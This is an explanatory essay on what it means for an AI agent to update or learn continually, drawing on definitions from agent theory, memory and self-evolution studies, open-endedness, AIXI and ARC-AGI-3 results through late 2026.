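Claude's weights may have stayed the same throughout the work on the Riemann hypothesis, while the surrounding notes and code kept growing. Whether that counts as updating depends on which of these are part of the agent and how long a change must last.

### The agent as a loop

An agent repeats three steps: it receives an observation, updates its state and chooses an action. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, write this loop with two functions:

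sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ is drawn from π(sₜ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- t counts the steps.
- oₜ is the observation that the agent receives at step t.
- aₜ is the action that it takes at step t.
- sₜ is its state, which includes its memory and its weights.
- u is the update rule, which works out the new state from the old state, the last action and the new observation.
- π is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in a given state.

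For example, a robot vacuum cleaner drives forward and hits a table leg. Driving forward is the action, and the bump is the observation. The update rule adds an obstacle to the robot's map, which is part of its state. The policy uses the map to pick a direction, so the next day the robot steers around the table. A robot without a map hits the same table leg every day.

In this notation, π never changes, even though people often describe learning as a change of policy. If training adjusts a network's weights, the weights are part of s, and π is the fixed instruction to run the network with its current weights. Abel and colleagues point out that we can treat any such change as part of the state update. The notation therefore covers every agent built by 2023 whose updates involve no randomness.

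The updating condition requires a change in state that lasts and affects what the agent does later. If any change in state were enough, even the simplest chatbot would pass, because its context changes with every word it reads. A tester could check for a lasting change with two identical copies of an agent. One copy works for a day while the other stays switched off. The tester then closes every session and gives both copies the same new task. If their behavior differs by more than the normal variation between runs, the first copy's state has changed in a lasting way.

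For an agent built around a language model, it helps to split the state into four parts, s = (c, m, θ, k), where c is the context, m the external memory, θ the weights, and k the agent's own code and tools.

### Four places where a change can last

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) distinguishes between agents that learn by storing text, by changing their weights and by changing their own code. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) group changes by whether they affect the model or a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They describe changes to the model as slower and more stable, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse.

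| Place | How long a change lasts | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Context | until the session ends or the text no longer fits | anything the frozen model can do with the right text in front of it |
| External memory | until someone deletes or overwrites the record | the same, but only when the agent finds the right record |
| Weights | until further training changes them again | any behavior, even with nothing to look up |
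| Code and tools | until someone rewrites them | what the model sees, what it can do and what it stores |

External memory is the most common way to make a change outlast a session. *Memento-Skills* (2026) calls this "deployment-time learning". The agent reads a relevant skill from its store, uses it, and then revises the store based on how well it worked, while the weights stay frozen. The store becomes unwieldy if it keeps growing, but *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) notes that heavy compression may discard something critical.

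Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare such a store to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps you only when you think to look it up, while a lesson you have absorbed is always with you. After any number of sessions, an agent that learns only through notes still has the weights it started with, which they write as θₜ = θ₀. They accept that the whole system may still improve a great deal.

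They also prove that notes can be an inefficient way to learn how things combine. Suppose a field has 100 concepts, which make 4,950 pairs, and the right answer for each pair follows from a rule the model doesn't know. With some examples from its notes, the frozen model gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right. To get 90% right overall, it needs notes on at least 75% of the pairs, or about 3,700, because 75% + (25% × 60%) = 90%. Training the weights could take far fewer examples if the rule is simple. But this advantage disappears if the frozen model can work out the rule from the examples in its context, which a stronger model is more likely to do.

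In one experiment, a model controlling a simulated robot arm gained more from consulting stored lessons than from being trained on them. Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, had the model reach for a cube while consulting lessons and pictures from its own past attempts, then trained copies of it on this behavior to see whether the experience would carry over into the weights. Copies trained on both the lessons and the actions did only 1 percentage point better than copies trained on the actions alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting a trained copy consult the stored lessons raised its success rate by 34 points without changing its weights. Tu suggests that training taught the copies a correction that was right on average, while the stored lessons gave them the right correction for a particular situation. On a harder task, the stored lessons helped by only 6 points, which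 was inconclusive. Tu tried only one training recipe, so others might put more of the experience into the weights.

An agent's weights can change during use, as they do in the image generator that Lin and colleagues left trainable. If a user asks for a green banana, a frozen language model splits the request into conditions, such as "banana" and "green", and checks the picture against each one. The generator gets up to about five tries. If one succeeds, Lin and colleagues pair it with each failure and train the generator to prefer the success. The new weights then affect every later picture, including pictures of other things. The main danger of changing weights is therefore catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material can erase older skills.

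The agent's own code can change too. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let models with frozen weights rewrite their harness, the program that runs a model in a loop, selects its input and carries out its commands. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 tasks, read the full records of its attempts and edited the harness it was running on. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness grew from 49 lines to 430 and gained code for shortening long outputs, condensing its history and getting Sol's work reviewed. Sol's scores on tasks it hadn't practiced rose by about 5 points. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna ended up with a harness that did worse than the original 49 lines.

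### The same task on Monday and Thursday

Suppose a laboratory uses an agent to import data from an old weather station. The station records temperatures in tenths of a degree, but its files don't include the unit. On Monday, the agent reads 215 as 215 degrees and the database rejects the file. The agent spends an hour finding the manual and working out that the temperature was 21.5 degrees. On Thursday, the station sends another file, and the agent opens it in a new session.

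The four configurations below start with the same model. The symbol ∅ means an empty context, a subscript 0 marks a part unchanged since Monday morning, and a subscript 1 marks a part that Monday's experience has changed.

| Configuration | State on Thursday morning | What happens on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | (∅, m₀, θ₀, k₀) | The agent makes the same mistake and loses another hour. |
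| Notes | (∅, m₁, θ₀, k₀) | The agent finds its note about the station and imports the file in a minute. |
| Overnight training | (∅, m₀, θ₁, k₀) | The agent reads the numbers correctly without looking anything up, if the training worked. |
| New tool | (∅, m₀, θ₀, k₁) | A converter that the agent wrote on Monday fixes the file before the model sees it. |

If the second file had arrived on Monday afternoon, in the same session, all four would have handled it. A test for lasting change therefore has to include a break long enough to clear the context.

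The three configurations that remember look alike on Thursday but would differ on other files. Suppose the next file comes from a humidity sensor that also records in tenths. The agent with notes might read its note about temperature and guess that the same applies, while the converter would do nothing because it doesn't recognize the file. The trained model might get the humidity right, but it might also start dividing temperatures from a modern station by ten. The laboratory could also undo some of these changes more easily than others. Deleting the note or the converter returns the agent to its Monday morning state, whereas undoing the training means restoring a saved copy of the old weights and losing anything else the model has learned since.

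### The self-evolving agent

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, by Huan-ang Gao, Jiayi Geng and colleagues, describes an agent system Π by its architecture, models, context and tools, with memory as part of the context. After each task, a strategy f turns the system into a new one:

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Here τ is the record of what the agent observed and did, and r is the feedback it received. The aim is to find the f that gives the highest total score over a whole sequence of tasks, so an agent loses points if it performs badly for a long time before improving.

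Under the survey's operational definition, the agent must make these changes with the explicit goal of improving its future performance. The survey also sets three criteria.

The updates must result from the agent's own experience. This excludes a chatbot whose maker releases a new version trained on licensed books, and a navigation system that downloads new maps. The survey also excludes standard distillation, in which a model trains on another model's outputs regardless of its own experience.

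The updates must have a persistent effect on the agent's policy. A chatbot doesn't meet this requirement by answering in French for the rest of a conversation at the user's request, because it forgets the request afterwards. A system that logs everything it does but never reads the log also fails, because the log doesn't affect its behavior.

Finally, the agent must be able to explore or start learning on its own initiative. A spam filter that its owner retrains every night on messages users have marked as spam does not meet this condition. Its mistakes drive the updates, and the effects last, but people supply the labels and a timer starts the training. The survey calls this "passive" learning.

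Initiative is the hardest of these to judge. If a programmer tells an agent to write down a lesson after every task, the agent chooses the lesson but not when to write it. The survey covers a range from "proto-evolution", in which people still arrange much of the process, to "strong self-evolution", in which the agent diagnoses and reorganizes itself, and doesn't try to draw a sharp line. That is sensible for a survey of a young field, but a yes-or-no definition would need a cutoff somewhere in that range.

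Self-evolution is also narrower than the updating condition. An agent that picks up bad habits from its users, without aiming to improve, has changed its state lastingly but isn't self-evolving. Some accounts of self-improvement are narrower still. In their history of the field, Ren and colleagues describe Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as a learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its play improved while its learning algorithm stayed fixed. By that standard, an agent that only adds notes isn't self-improving either, although Ren and colleagues include changes to memory in their own classification.

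### One agent, two descriptions

A program can play rock-paper-scissors by counting its opponent's moves and playing whatever beats the most common one. We can say it learns, because its play changes as its counts change. But we can also say it follows one fixed rule, which takes the list of the opponent's past moves and returns the move that beats the most common one. Both descriptions predict the same move in every possible game, so we can't find out which is correct by watching it play.

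We can describe any agent with a memory as a fixed function of its history. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function λ that takes the whole history of actions and observations and gives the probability of each next action. As the agent gains experience, the history gets longer but λ stays the same. Under this definition, an agent that retrains its weights every night is as fixed as one that forgets everything.

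We can look inside the machine to see whether it stores counts, notes or new weights, but we first have to decide where its boundary is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. They repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. It makes sense to treat the stick as part of the person if they are using it to feel their way around a room, but as a separate object if they are just looking at it.

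Whether the weather-station agent with notes updates depends on where we draw its boundary, and at least three boundaries are plausible. If the agent is only the neural network, the notes are part of its surroundings, and it never updates, even when it reads them. If the notes are part of the agent, it updated on Monday. If we also include the company that made the model, even a chatbot without memory counts as updating, as long as the company trains each year's version on users' conversations.

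The 2025 paper quotes the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to. The updating condition is still meaningful, but we have to agree first on which parts belong to the agent, just as we have to agree on a city's limits before we can count its population. "Its state changes lastingly" needs a list of those parts to be an operational definition. Without one, two testers could examine the same system, agree about everything in it and still disagree about whether the agent had updated.

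### A search that never stops

In their 2023 paper on continual learning, Abel and colleagues define a continual learner by whether it ever settles on one of a set of policies stated in advance, which they call a basis. The basis "generates" an agent if some learning rule σ, which picks a member of the basis after each history, can reproduce everything the agent does. The agent "reaches" the basis if, after some possible history, it would behave like a single member forever. An agent is a continual learner relative to a basis if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis.

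One possible basis has three policies: always rock, always paper and always scissors. With this basis, the counting program is a continual learner against an opponent who might play anything, because a long enough run of scissors would make it switch, however far ahead rock is in the counts. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the program plays paper from the second round on, so it has settled and isn't a continual learner. If we add the counting rule itself to the basis, the program has nothing left to search for against any opponent, because it is already in the basis.

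A continual learner needn't get any better, and it needn't be open-ended either, since the counting program can switch forever without producing anything new.

Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many bases that generate it without including it, so we can describe any agent as searching for something. They answer the objection that this makes their definition vacuous by arguing that any definition of continual learning probably needs some arbitrary reference point, and that engineering narrows the choice of basis in practice. For a neural network, the obvious basis is every possible setting of the weights, and the learning rule is the training algorithm.

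This reply works well for an engineer who has already chosen a network, but less well for a regulator, because a developer could pick whichever basis gives the preferred answer. For example, an agent with frozen weights and a growing file of notes isn't a continual learner if the basis is all settings of the weights, but it may be one if the basis is all combinations of weights and notes. A legal definition would therefore have to name the basis.

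No test lasts forever, so none can confirm that an agent never settles. Abel and colleagues also show that, as with the halting problem, no program can decide in every case whether an agent will settle. A usable test would have to replace "never" with a period and a tolerance. For example, it might require the agent's performance on a fixed set of tasks to keep changing by a measurable amount throughout a year of use.

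*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) applies the definition to systems that companies run. Most companies train a system, freeze it and retrain it when it gets worse. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should instead keep learning if it can't reach the best policy with the resources it has but still receives feedback on how well it is doing.

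The smallest example is a network with 64 adjustable numbers, so the basis is every possible setting of those numbers. The training algorithm changes them in steps, and if the steps shrink to zero, the network ends up with one setting and isn't a continual learner. The network never settles if the algorithm keeps adjusting its step size so that the steps never shrink to zero.

Their larger examples again raise the question of what counts as part of the agent. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its maker takes about two hours to collect data on which suggestions programmers accept, train on it and release an updated model. One update led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Each released model stays fixed while people use it, so Cursor Tab is a continual learner only if we count the company's training process as part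 of it.

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a kind of learning rule. They distinguish retraining that the agent triggers itself, which they regard as genuine continual learning, from retraining that engineers decide on. This distinction is close to the survey's third criterion and equally hard to apply when engineers have written a program that decides when to retrain. They also allow that in-context learning could count as a learning rule, with the context treated as part of the agent's state, but leave open whether a finite context is enough.

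### A frozen model that learned banking rules

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much an agent can improve when only its external memory changes. The study used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a customer played by another AI model. The agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. It starts without the rules and must search about 700 policy documents to find them.

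Each agent attempted every task four times, and finished one round of all 97 before starting the next. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

- In the baseline, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next.
- In the "experience" condition, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson to its memory.
- In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

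Each lesson was a rule for what to do when a customer is in a particular situation. The agent could search these rules in later conversations, but it never saw feedback during a conversation. The first model was Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download. The second was the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which Tablan and colleagues didn't run in the experience condition because of the cost.

| Model and condition | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
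|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, baseline | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, experience | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, instruction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, baseline | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, instruction | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

With instruction, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 26 to 48. The baselines stayed roughly flat. Since the weights were frozen, only the memory could have carried information from one round to the next.

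One objection is that the instructed agents were told the answers and then given the same questions again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the memory contained general rules, that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that each model also benefited from reading the other's memory. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because both models worked on the same 97 tasks, so answers recorded by one would also help the other. Another of their results also suggests that lessons from one task hardly helped with the rest. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from nearly all the other tasks, yet the agents did about as well in that round as the baseline.

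The experience condition avoids this objection because the agent never saw a correct answer, but its gain over the baseline was only 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2. The three researchers ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, but they have released their data and code for others to check.

In a second experiment, each model read the memory that the other had built under instruction, and could no longer add to it. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 24.8% to 31.4%. The two experiments give different results under the definitions above:

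| Definition | Agent that writes to its memory | Agent that only reads a finished memory |
|---|---|---|
| The weights change | no | no |
| The state changes lastingly, with the memory as part of the agent | yes | no |
| Self-evolving agent | experience and persistence, yes; initiative, doubtful | no |
| Continual learner, relative to all settings of the weights | no | no |
| Continual learner, relative to all combinations of weights and memory | four rounds are too few to tell | no |

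It is doubtful that the agent showed initiative, because the test software prompted it to reflect after every conversation and supplied the verdict. The agent decided what to write and when to search, but it never sought out anything to learn.

The read-only version of Mistral Large meets none of these definitions, yet it scored 28.9%, higher than even the 24% that the learning version reached in its last round. But the lessons it read came from Claude Sonnet 5's experience, so another agent had to do the updating first.

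## The case that superintelligence must keep learning

Mistral Large did best at the banking tasks when it used lessons that another model had learned. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence must keep learning therefore has to explain why it couldn't rely entirely on lessons learned earlier. The main arguments start from scientific discovery, ordinary jobs, the mathematics of ideal agents, and games that come without instructions.

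### Endless discovery

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues, starts from discovery. Its argument has three premises:

- A superintelligence performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
- People gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a superintelligence must be capable of this too.
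- A system can stay open-ended only by continually adapting to what it has already produced.

If all of these are true, a superintelligence must keep adapting.

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer, who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as scientific papers or aircraft designs. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later one, artifact number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in this prediction and E[ℓ(t, T)] its average value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

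- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that there is always a later artifact that the observer would find even harder to predict. Learnability means that the more artifacts the observer has seen, the better they can predict the rest. Hughes and colleagues imagine a student reading a research lab's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations surprising and quantum mechanics even more so, but each paper makes the later ones easier to predict.

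A television that shows random noise is learnable but not novel. Suppose each dot on the screen is black or white with equal probability, and an observer starts out expecting 90% of the dots to be black. The observer's average surprise is about 1.74 bits per dot. As they watch, they learn to expect equal numbers of black and white dots, and their average surprise falls to 1 bit. But at any given moment, next year's noise is no harder for the observer to predict than tomorrow's, so the television isn't novel. If somebody instead keeps switching to channels with new, arbitrary patterns, the television is novel but not learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

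Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to several AI systems, with humans as the main observers:

| System | Artifacts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | the policies (ways of choosing moves) that it went through in training | open-ended, but only at Go |
| AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world | saved versions of the agent from its training | open-ended for about a month, after which novelty levels off |
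| POET, which evolves agents together with obstacle courses | pairs of agents and courses | open-ended until the agents can solve every possible course |
| Foundation models of 2024, such as large language models | the models' outputs | not open-ended for an observer who can model the training data |

The definition partly supports the premise about adapting, because it implies that something has to change if a model is to keep producing new things. Suppose we give a frozen model the same prompt every day and clear its context after each answer. All its answers come from one fixed probability distribution, so E[ℓ(t, T)] is the same for every T after t. Later answers are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and the model fails the novelty condition for every observer.

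But the distribution can change every day without any change to the weights, if we put the model's previous answers into its context and ask for something different. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use its context to recombine ideas in an open-ended way, if it had an external measure of which results were valid. The change could also come from outside the system, as when a mathematician asks it a new question every morning.

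The AlphaGo example also supports a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. AlphaGo's open-ended sequence consists of successive versions from its training, and Lee Sedol lost to just one of them. That version played better than nearly anyone, but it wasn't open-ended by itself, because a good enough observer would eventually learn to predict how it plays. Only the training process that produced it was open-ended. Hughes and colleagues could reply that Go has fixed rules, whereas a general superintelligence has to make discoveries in a world with far more to find out.

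A better reason for the player itself to learn is that a frozen program could lose to the same trick every time someone tried it. Hughes and colleagues mention that researchers used a computer search to find strategies that beat imitations of AlphaZero, and that amateurs can learn these strategies. The same problem would arise in any field where opponents look for weaknesses, such as computer security or fraud detection. A system that learned from each defeat would be much harder to exploit.

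The case also depends on how long a superintelligence has to remain open-ended. Hughes and colleagues distinguish between infinite open-endedness and open-endedness up to a time horizon, and they give an example of the latter that undermines their premise about adapting. If someone reads a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of difficulty, the articles may be both novel and learnable until the reader's memory is full, even though the copy never adapts. Similarly, a frozen system that had worked out a century of science during training could publish a paper a day, and human readers might find the series open-ended for the rest of their lives.

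Hughes and colleagues think it is unlikely that anyone could collect such a store of knowledge efficiently in advance, because discoveries depend on trying things and seeing what happens. This is plausible, and no store could contain the results of an outbreak that hasn't happened yet. But they don't claim that such a store is impossible, so their conclusion is a prediction about the most efficient way to build a superintelligence rather than a consequence of what the word means.

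### The predicted plateau

Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that models would soon stop improving if developers only scaled up training on passive data, meaning data that the model had no part in producing. Developers didn't rely on passive data alone, so the very fast AI progress since then doesn't show that the prediction was wrong.

Training on text from the internet, known as pre-training, was the main way to improve language models until 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that models with only pre-training still do badly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019 that take people about 30 seconds each. Scores rose when OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

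Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which uses scores for the model's own attempts at problems. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In November 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that companies had moved from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning. He said they now seemed to use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, although he was relying on what people said on Twitter.

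We can't tell whether passive data alone would have led to a plateau, because nobody ran that experiment at the largest scale. Genewein and colleagues note that performance has often risen predictably with data and computing power, but that high-quality text may run out later this decade. Hughes and colleagues were at least right that models would benefit from learning through their own attempts. But this learning happens during training, and developers normally freeze the weights before release. The history since 2024 is evidence that a very capable system must have learned from experience, which is a weaker claim than that it must keep learning.

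### A superintelligent fifteen-year-old

Sutskever gives learning a more central place in his own view of superintelligence. He told Patel that the term "AGI" had misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do everything. A human isn't an AGI by that standard, he said, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He would produce a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who knows little at first and could be sent to learn programming or medicine.

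Patel then suggested a formula: superintelligence is not a finished mind that knows every job but "a mind which can learn to do every single job". Sutskever answered, "Yes." People sometimes attribute the formula to Sutskever, but the wording is Patel's. The argument behind it is roughly this:

- No mind can start out with all the knowledge that every job requires.
- People can do their jobs anyway because they learn at work.
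- What matters for superintelligence is therefore the ability to learn any job, not the possession of every skill.

The premise about knowledge is less obvious for machines than for people. A language model can contain more medical knowledge than any 15-year-old, and perhaps more than most doctors, before it is used in a hospital. But its training can't have covered which of the hospital's machines gives false alarms, or that one surgeon always wants a second scan, because nobody has written these things down. Every workplace has thousands of such facts, and many of them change. This is good evidence that a system needs some way to learn at work, though keeping notes might be enough.

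Epoch AI gave models about as much background as a new employee would get, and they still made poor judgments, so missing knowledge isn't the only thing holding them back. Sutskever blames the way models learn. He compares them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, while another student practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, because learning a lot from little practice is a more general ability.

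One objection is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, and recalls that at five he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive. He doubts that it explains mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people probably have a fundamentally better way of learning. Even if he is right, a company could train a model that way and then freeze it. The comparison with people therefore shows how much machines can gain from learning better, but it doesn't show that they must keep learning after training.

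The formula also doesn't specify how quickly a machine must learn each job or how well it must do it. A machine that took 40 years to learn each job, and then did it about as well as an average employee, would satisfy the formula but wouldn't be very impressive. "Every single job" is still a demanding requirement, because no human lives long enough to learn them all. If there were 800 occupations and each took three years to learn, one person would need 2,400 years.

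Copies of a machine could learn all 800 occupations in three years if each learned a different one. Patel suggested that if the copies could then combine what they had learned, the result would in effect be superintelligent, even if none of them ever improved its own software. Genewein and colleagues also list sharing experience among the main advantages of digital minds, since identical copies can, for example, average the changes that training makes to their weights. But they caution that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn how to act yourself, so combining what the copies learned in 800 occupations could be much harder than copying files.

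Suppose the copies succeed. The learner view and a definition based on performance would then give different verdicts at different times:

| System | Can it do every job now? | Can it learn every job? |
|---|---|---|
| The beginner on its first day | no | yes |
| The combined system three years later | yes | yes |
| A copy of the combined system that can no longer learn | yes | no |

On the day of comparison, the frozen copy can do everything better than the beginner, so it is odd to call only the beginner superintelligent. But new laws, medicines and software would gradually make the copy's knowledge out of date, and the beginner would eventually overtake it unless the copy could read up on the changes. Which of them we should call superintelligent depends partly on whether we care about what the system can do this week or over the next twenty years.

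The learner view is also harder to test. Patel guesses that new employees at Sutskever's company become useful after about six months, so a fair test of learning might take that long for every job in the sample. The AI Futures Project's definition of TED-AI is a reasonable compromise. Under that definition, a system gets three months to prepare and is then judged on its work, whether it prepared by changing its weights, taking notes or building tools.

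### Why an ideal agent learns

Genewein and colleagues bring learning in through AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. One could turn their discussion into an argument for the updating condition:

- The Legg-Hutter score measures intelligence.
- AIXI has the highest possible score.
- AIXI is a learning algorithm.
- The most intelligent possible agent is therefore a learner, and anything that approaches it should be one too.

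Genewein and colleagues don't go that far. They compare AIXI with a network design and its training method over a whole lifetime because both start with no experience, which makes the comparison fair. Comparing AIXI with an already trained model would be fair only if AIXI were first given the same training data.

Scoring over a lifetime also counts early mistakes. Sutskever's 15-year-old would lose points for every month spent learning medicine, and a frozen model that already knew medicine would start well ahead. Genewein and colleagues say that a specialized design, such as a large language model, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to score higher only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

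AIXI learns by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world. It starts by giving simpler environments more probability, then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule as it observes the world. A simple example has only two possible environments: one where a vending machine always delivers a drink, and one where it delivers half the time. The second takes one more bit to describe, so AIXI starts with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. After three drinks in a row, the probability that the machine always works rises to 16/17, or about 94%. If the machine fails once, that probability drops to zero.

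AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time, given these probabilities. It experiments when it expects the information to be useful. Once it is certain enough about its environment, it has no reason to explore further and stops. So even an ideal agent may stop learning if its world is simple enough for it to find out what it needs to know.

AIXI's formula also never changes. The agent applies it to an ever longer history of its actions and observations, like a frozen model with an unlimited context that is never cleared. AIXI satisfies the updating condition if its history counts as part of its state, but it would fail a version that required changes to weights. AIXI needs to remember everything, and retraining is only one way to do that.

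A simple game shows how much this memory is worth. An agent makes 100 pulls on a row of levers. One lever always pays $1 and the others never pay, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that remembers its pulls tries a new lever each time until one pays, and then sticks with it. Its average winnings depend on how long it can remember:

| Memory | Two levers | Twenty levers |
|---|---|---|
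| never cleared | $99.50 | $90.50 |
| cleared after every ten pulls | $95.00 | $27.50 |
| none | $50.00 | $5.00 |

With two levers, the agent loses very little money when its memory is cleared, because it soon finds the right lever again. With twenty, it never finds the right lever in half of its ten-pull sessions and finds it late in many of the others, so it loses most of the money. A lasting memory therefore matters most for things that take longer than a single session to learn. An assistant that forgot every night how to use a new coffee machine would be only mildly annoying, because relearning takes a minute, but learning to run a hospital takes years.

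An agent whose developer had told it which lever pays would win the full $100 without learning anything. An ideal agent needs to learn because it doesn't know what kind of world it is in, but a trained model already contains a great deal of information about ours. The mathematics strongly supports learning whatever the developer couldn't have known in advance. We can't use AIXI to determine how much a real superintelligence would have to learn for this reason, because that is an empirical question.

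Genewein and colleagues think that present methods might lead toward this ideal. Training a large network to predict text can be seen as a rough, computationally feasible version of AIXI's method of prediction, and the network could in principle do much of its learning in its context. They add that today's models have clear limits in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. The first two limits are serious for a machine that depends on its context to remember everything.

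### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, puts learning into the definition of intelligence itself. In 2019, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

- With enough practice material, a developer can train a system to do almost any known task.
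- Skill at a known task may therefore reflect the developer's effort more than the system's intelligence.
- We learn more about a system's intelligence by seeing how quickly it masters something it wasn't prepared for.

The foundation therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The natural extension to superintelligence, which the foundation doesn't make itself, is a system that acquires skills far more efficiently than any human. Under that definition, a system that couldn't learn new skills wouldn't qualify, no matter how many it already had.

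ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's latest benchmark, tests this with 135 small video games, called environments. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player can use up to five keys and an undo action, and in some games can click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players need only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

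The score depends on how many actions the player takes on first contact with each game. If a reference human finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is:

S = (h / a)²

An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So when it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person could finish them all.

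The squared formula makes scores look low, and very different learners can get the same total. An AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than the reference human would be nearly as good a learner as the human, but would score only about 63%. An AI that exactly matched the human on levels worth 63% of the points and failed all the others would get the same score, even though it couldn't work out how to play some of the games.

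When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a top score of 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6, while The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists slightly different launch scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 0.37%. Progress was slow at first. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8, before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July.

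Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose very quickly, especially when the model could keep more of its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the July results for both ways of testing Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results, and thezvi quotes ARC Prize's November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
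|---|---|---|---|
| March | the best of four leading models | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's standard setup in September let the model select notes to carry forward during a game. The adapted setup also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves and compressed long histories instead of cutting them off. Chollet said in July that such settings are fair if the developer didn't design them for the benchmark and offers them to all its customers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline.

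By ARC Prize's measure, GPT-6 Astra learned these games faster than people did. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. It worked out the rules of each game and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Less than a year earlier, Sutskever had said that people were clearly better learners than models, but that is no longer true for short games of this kind.

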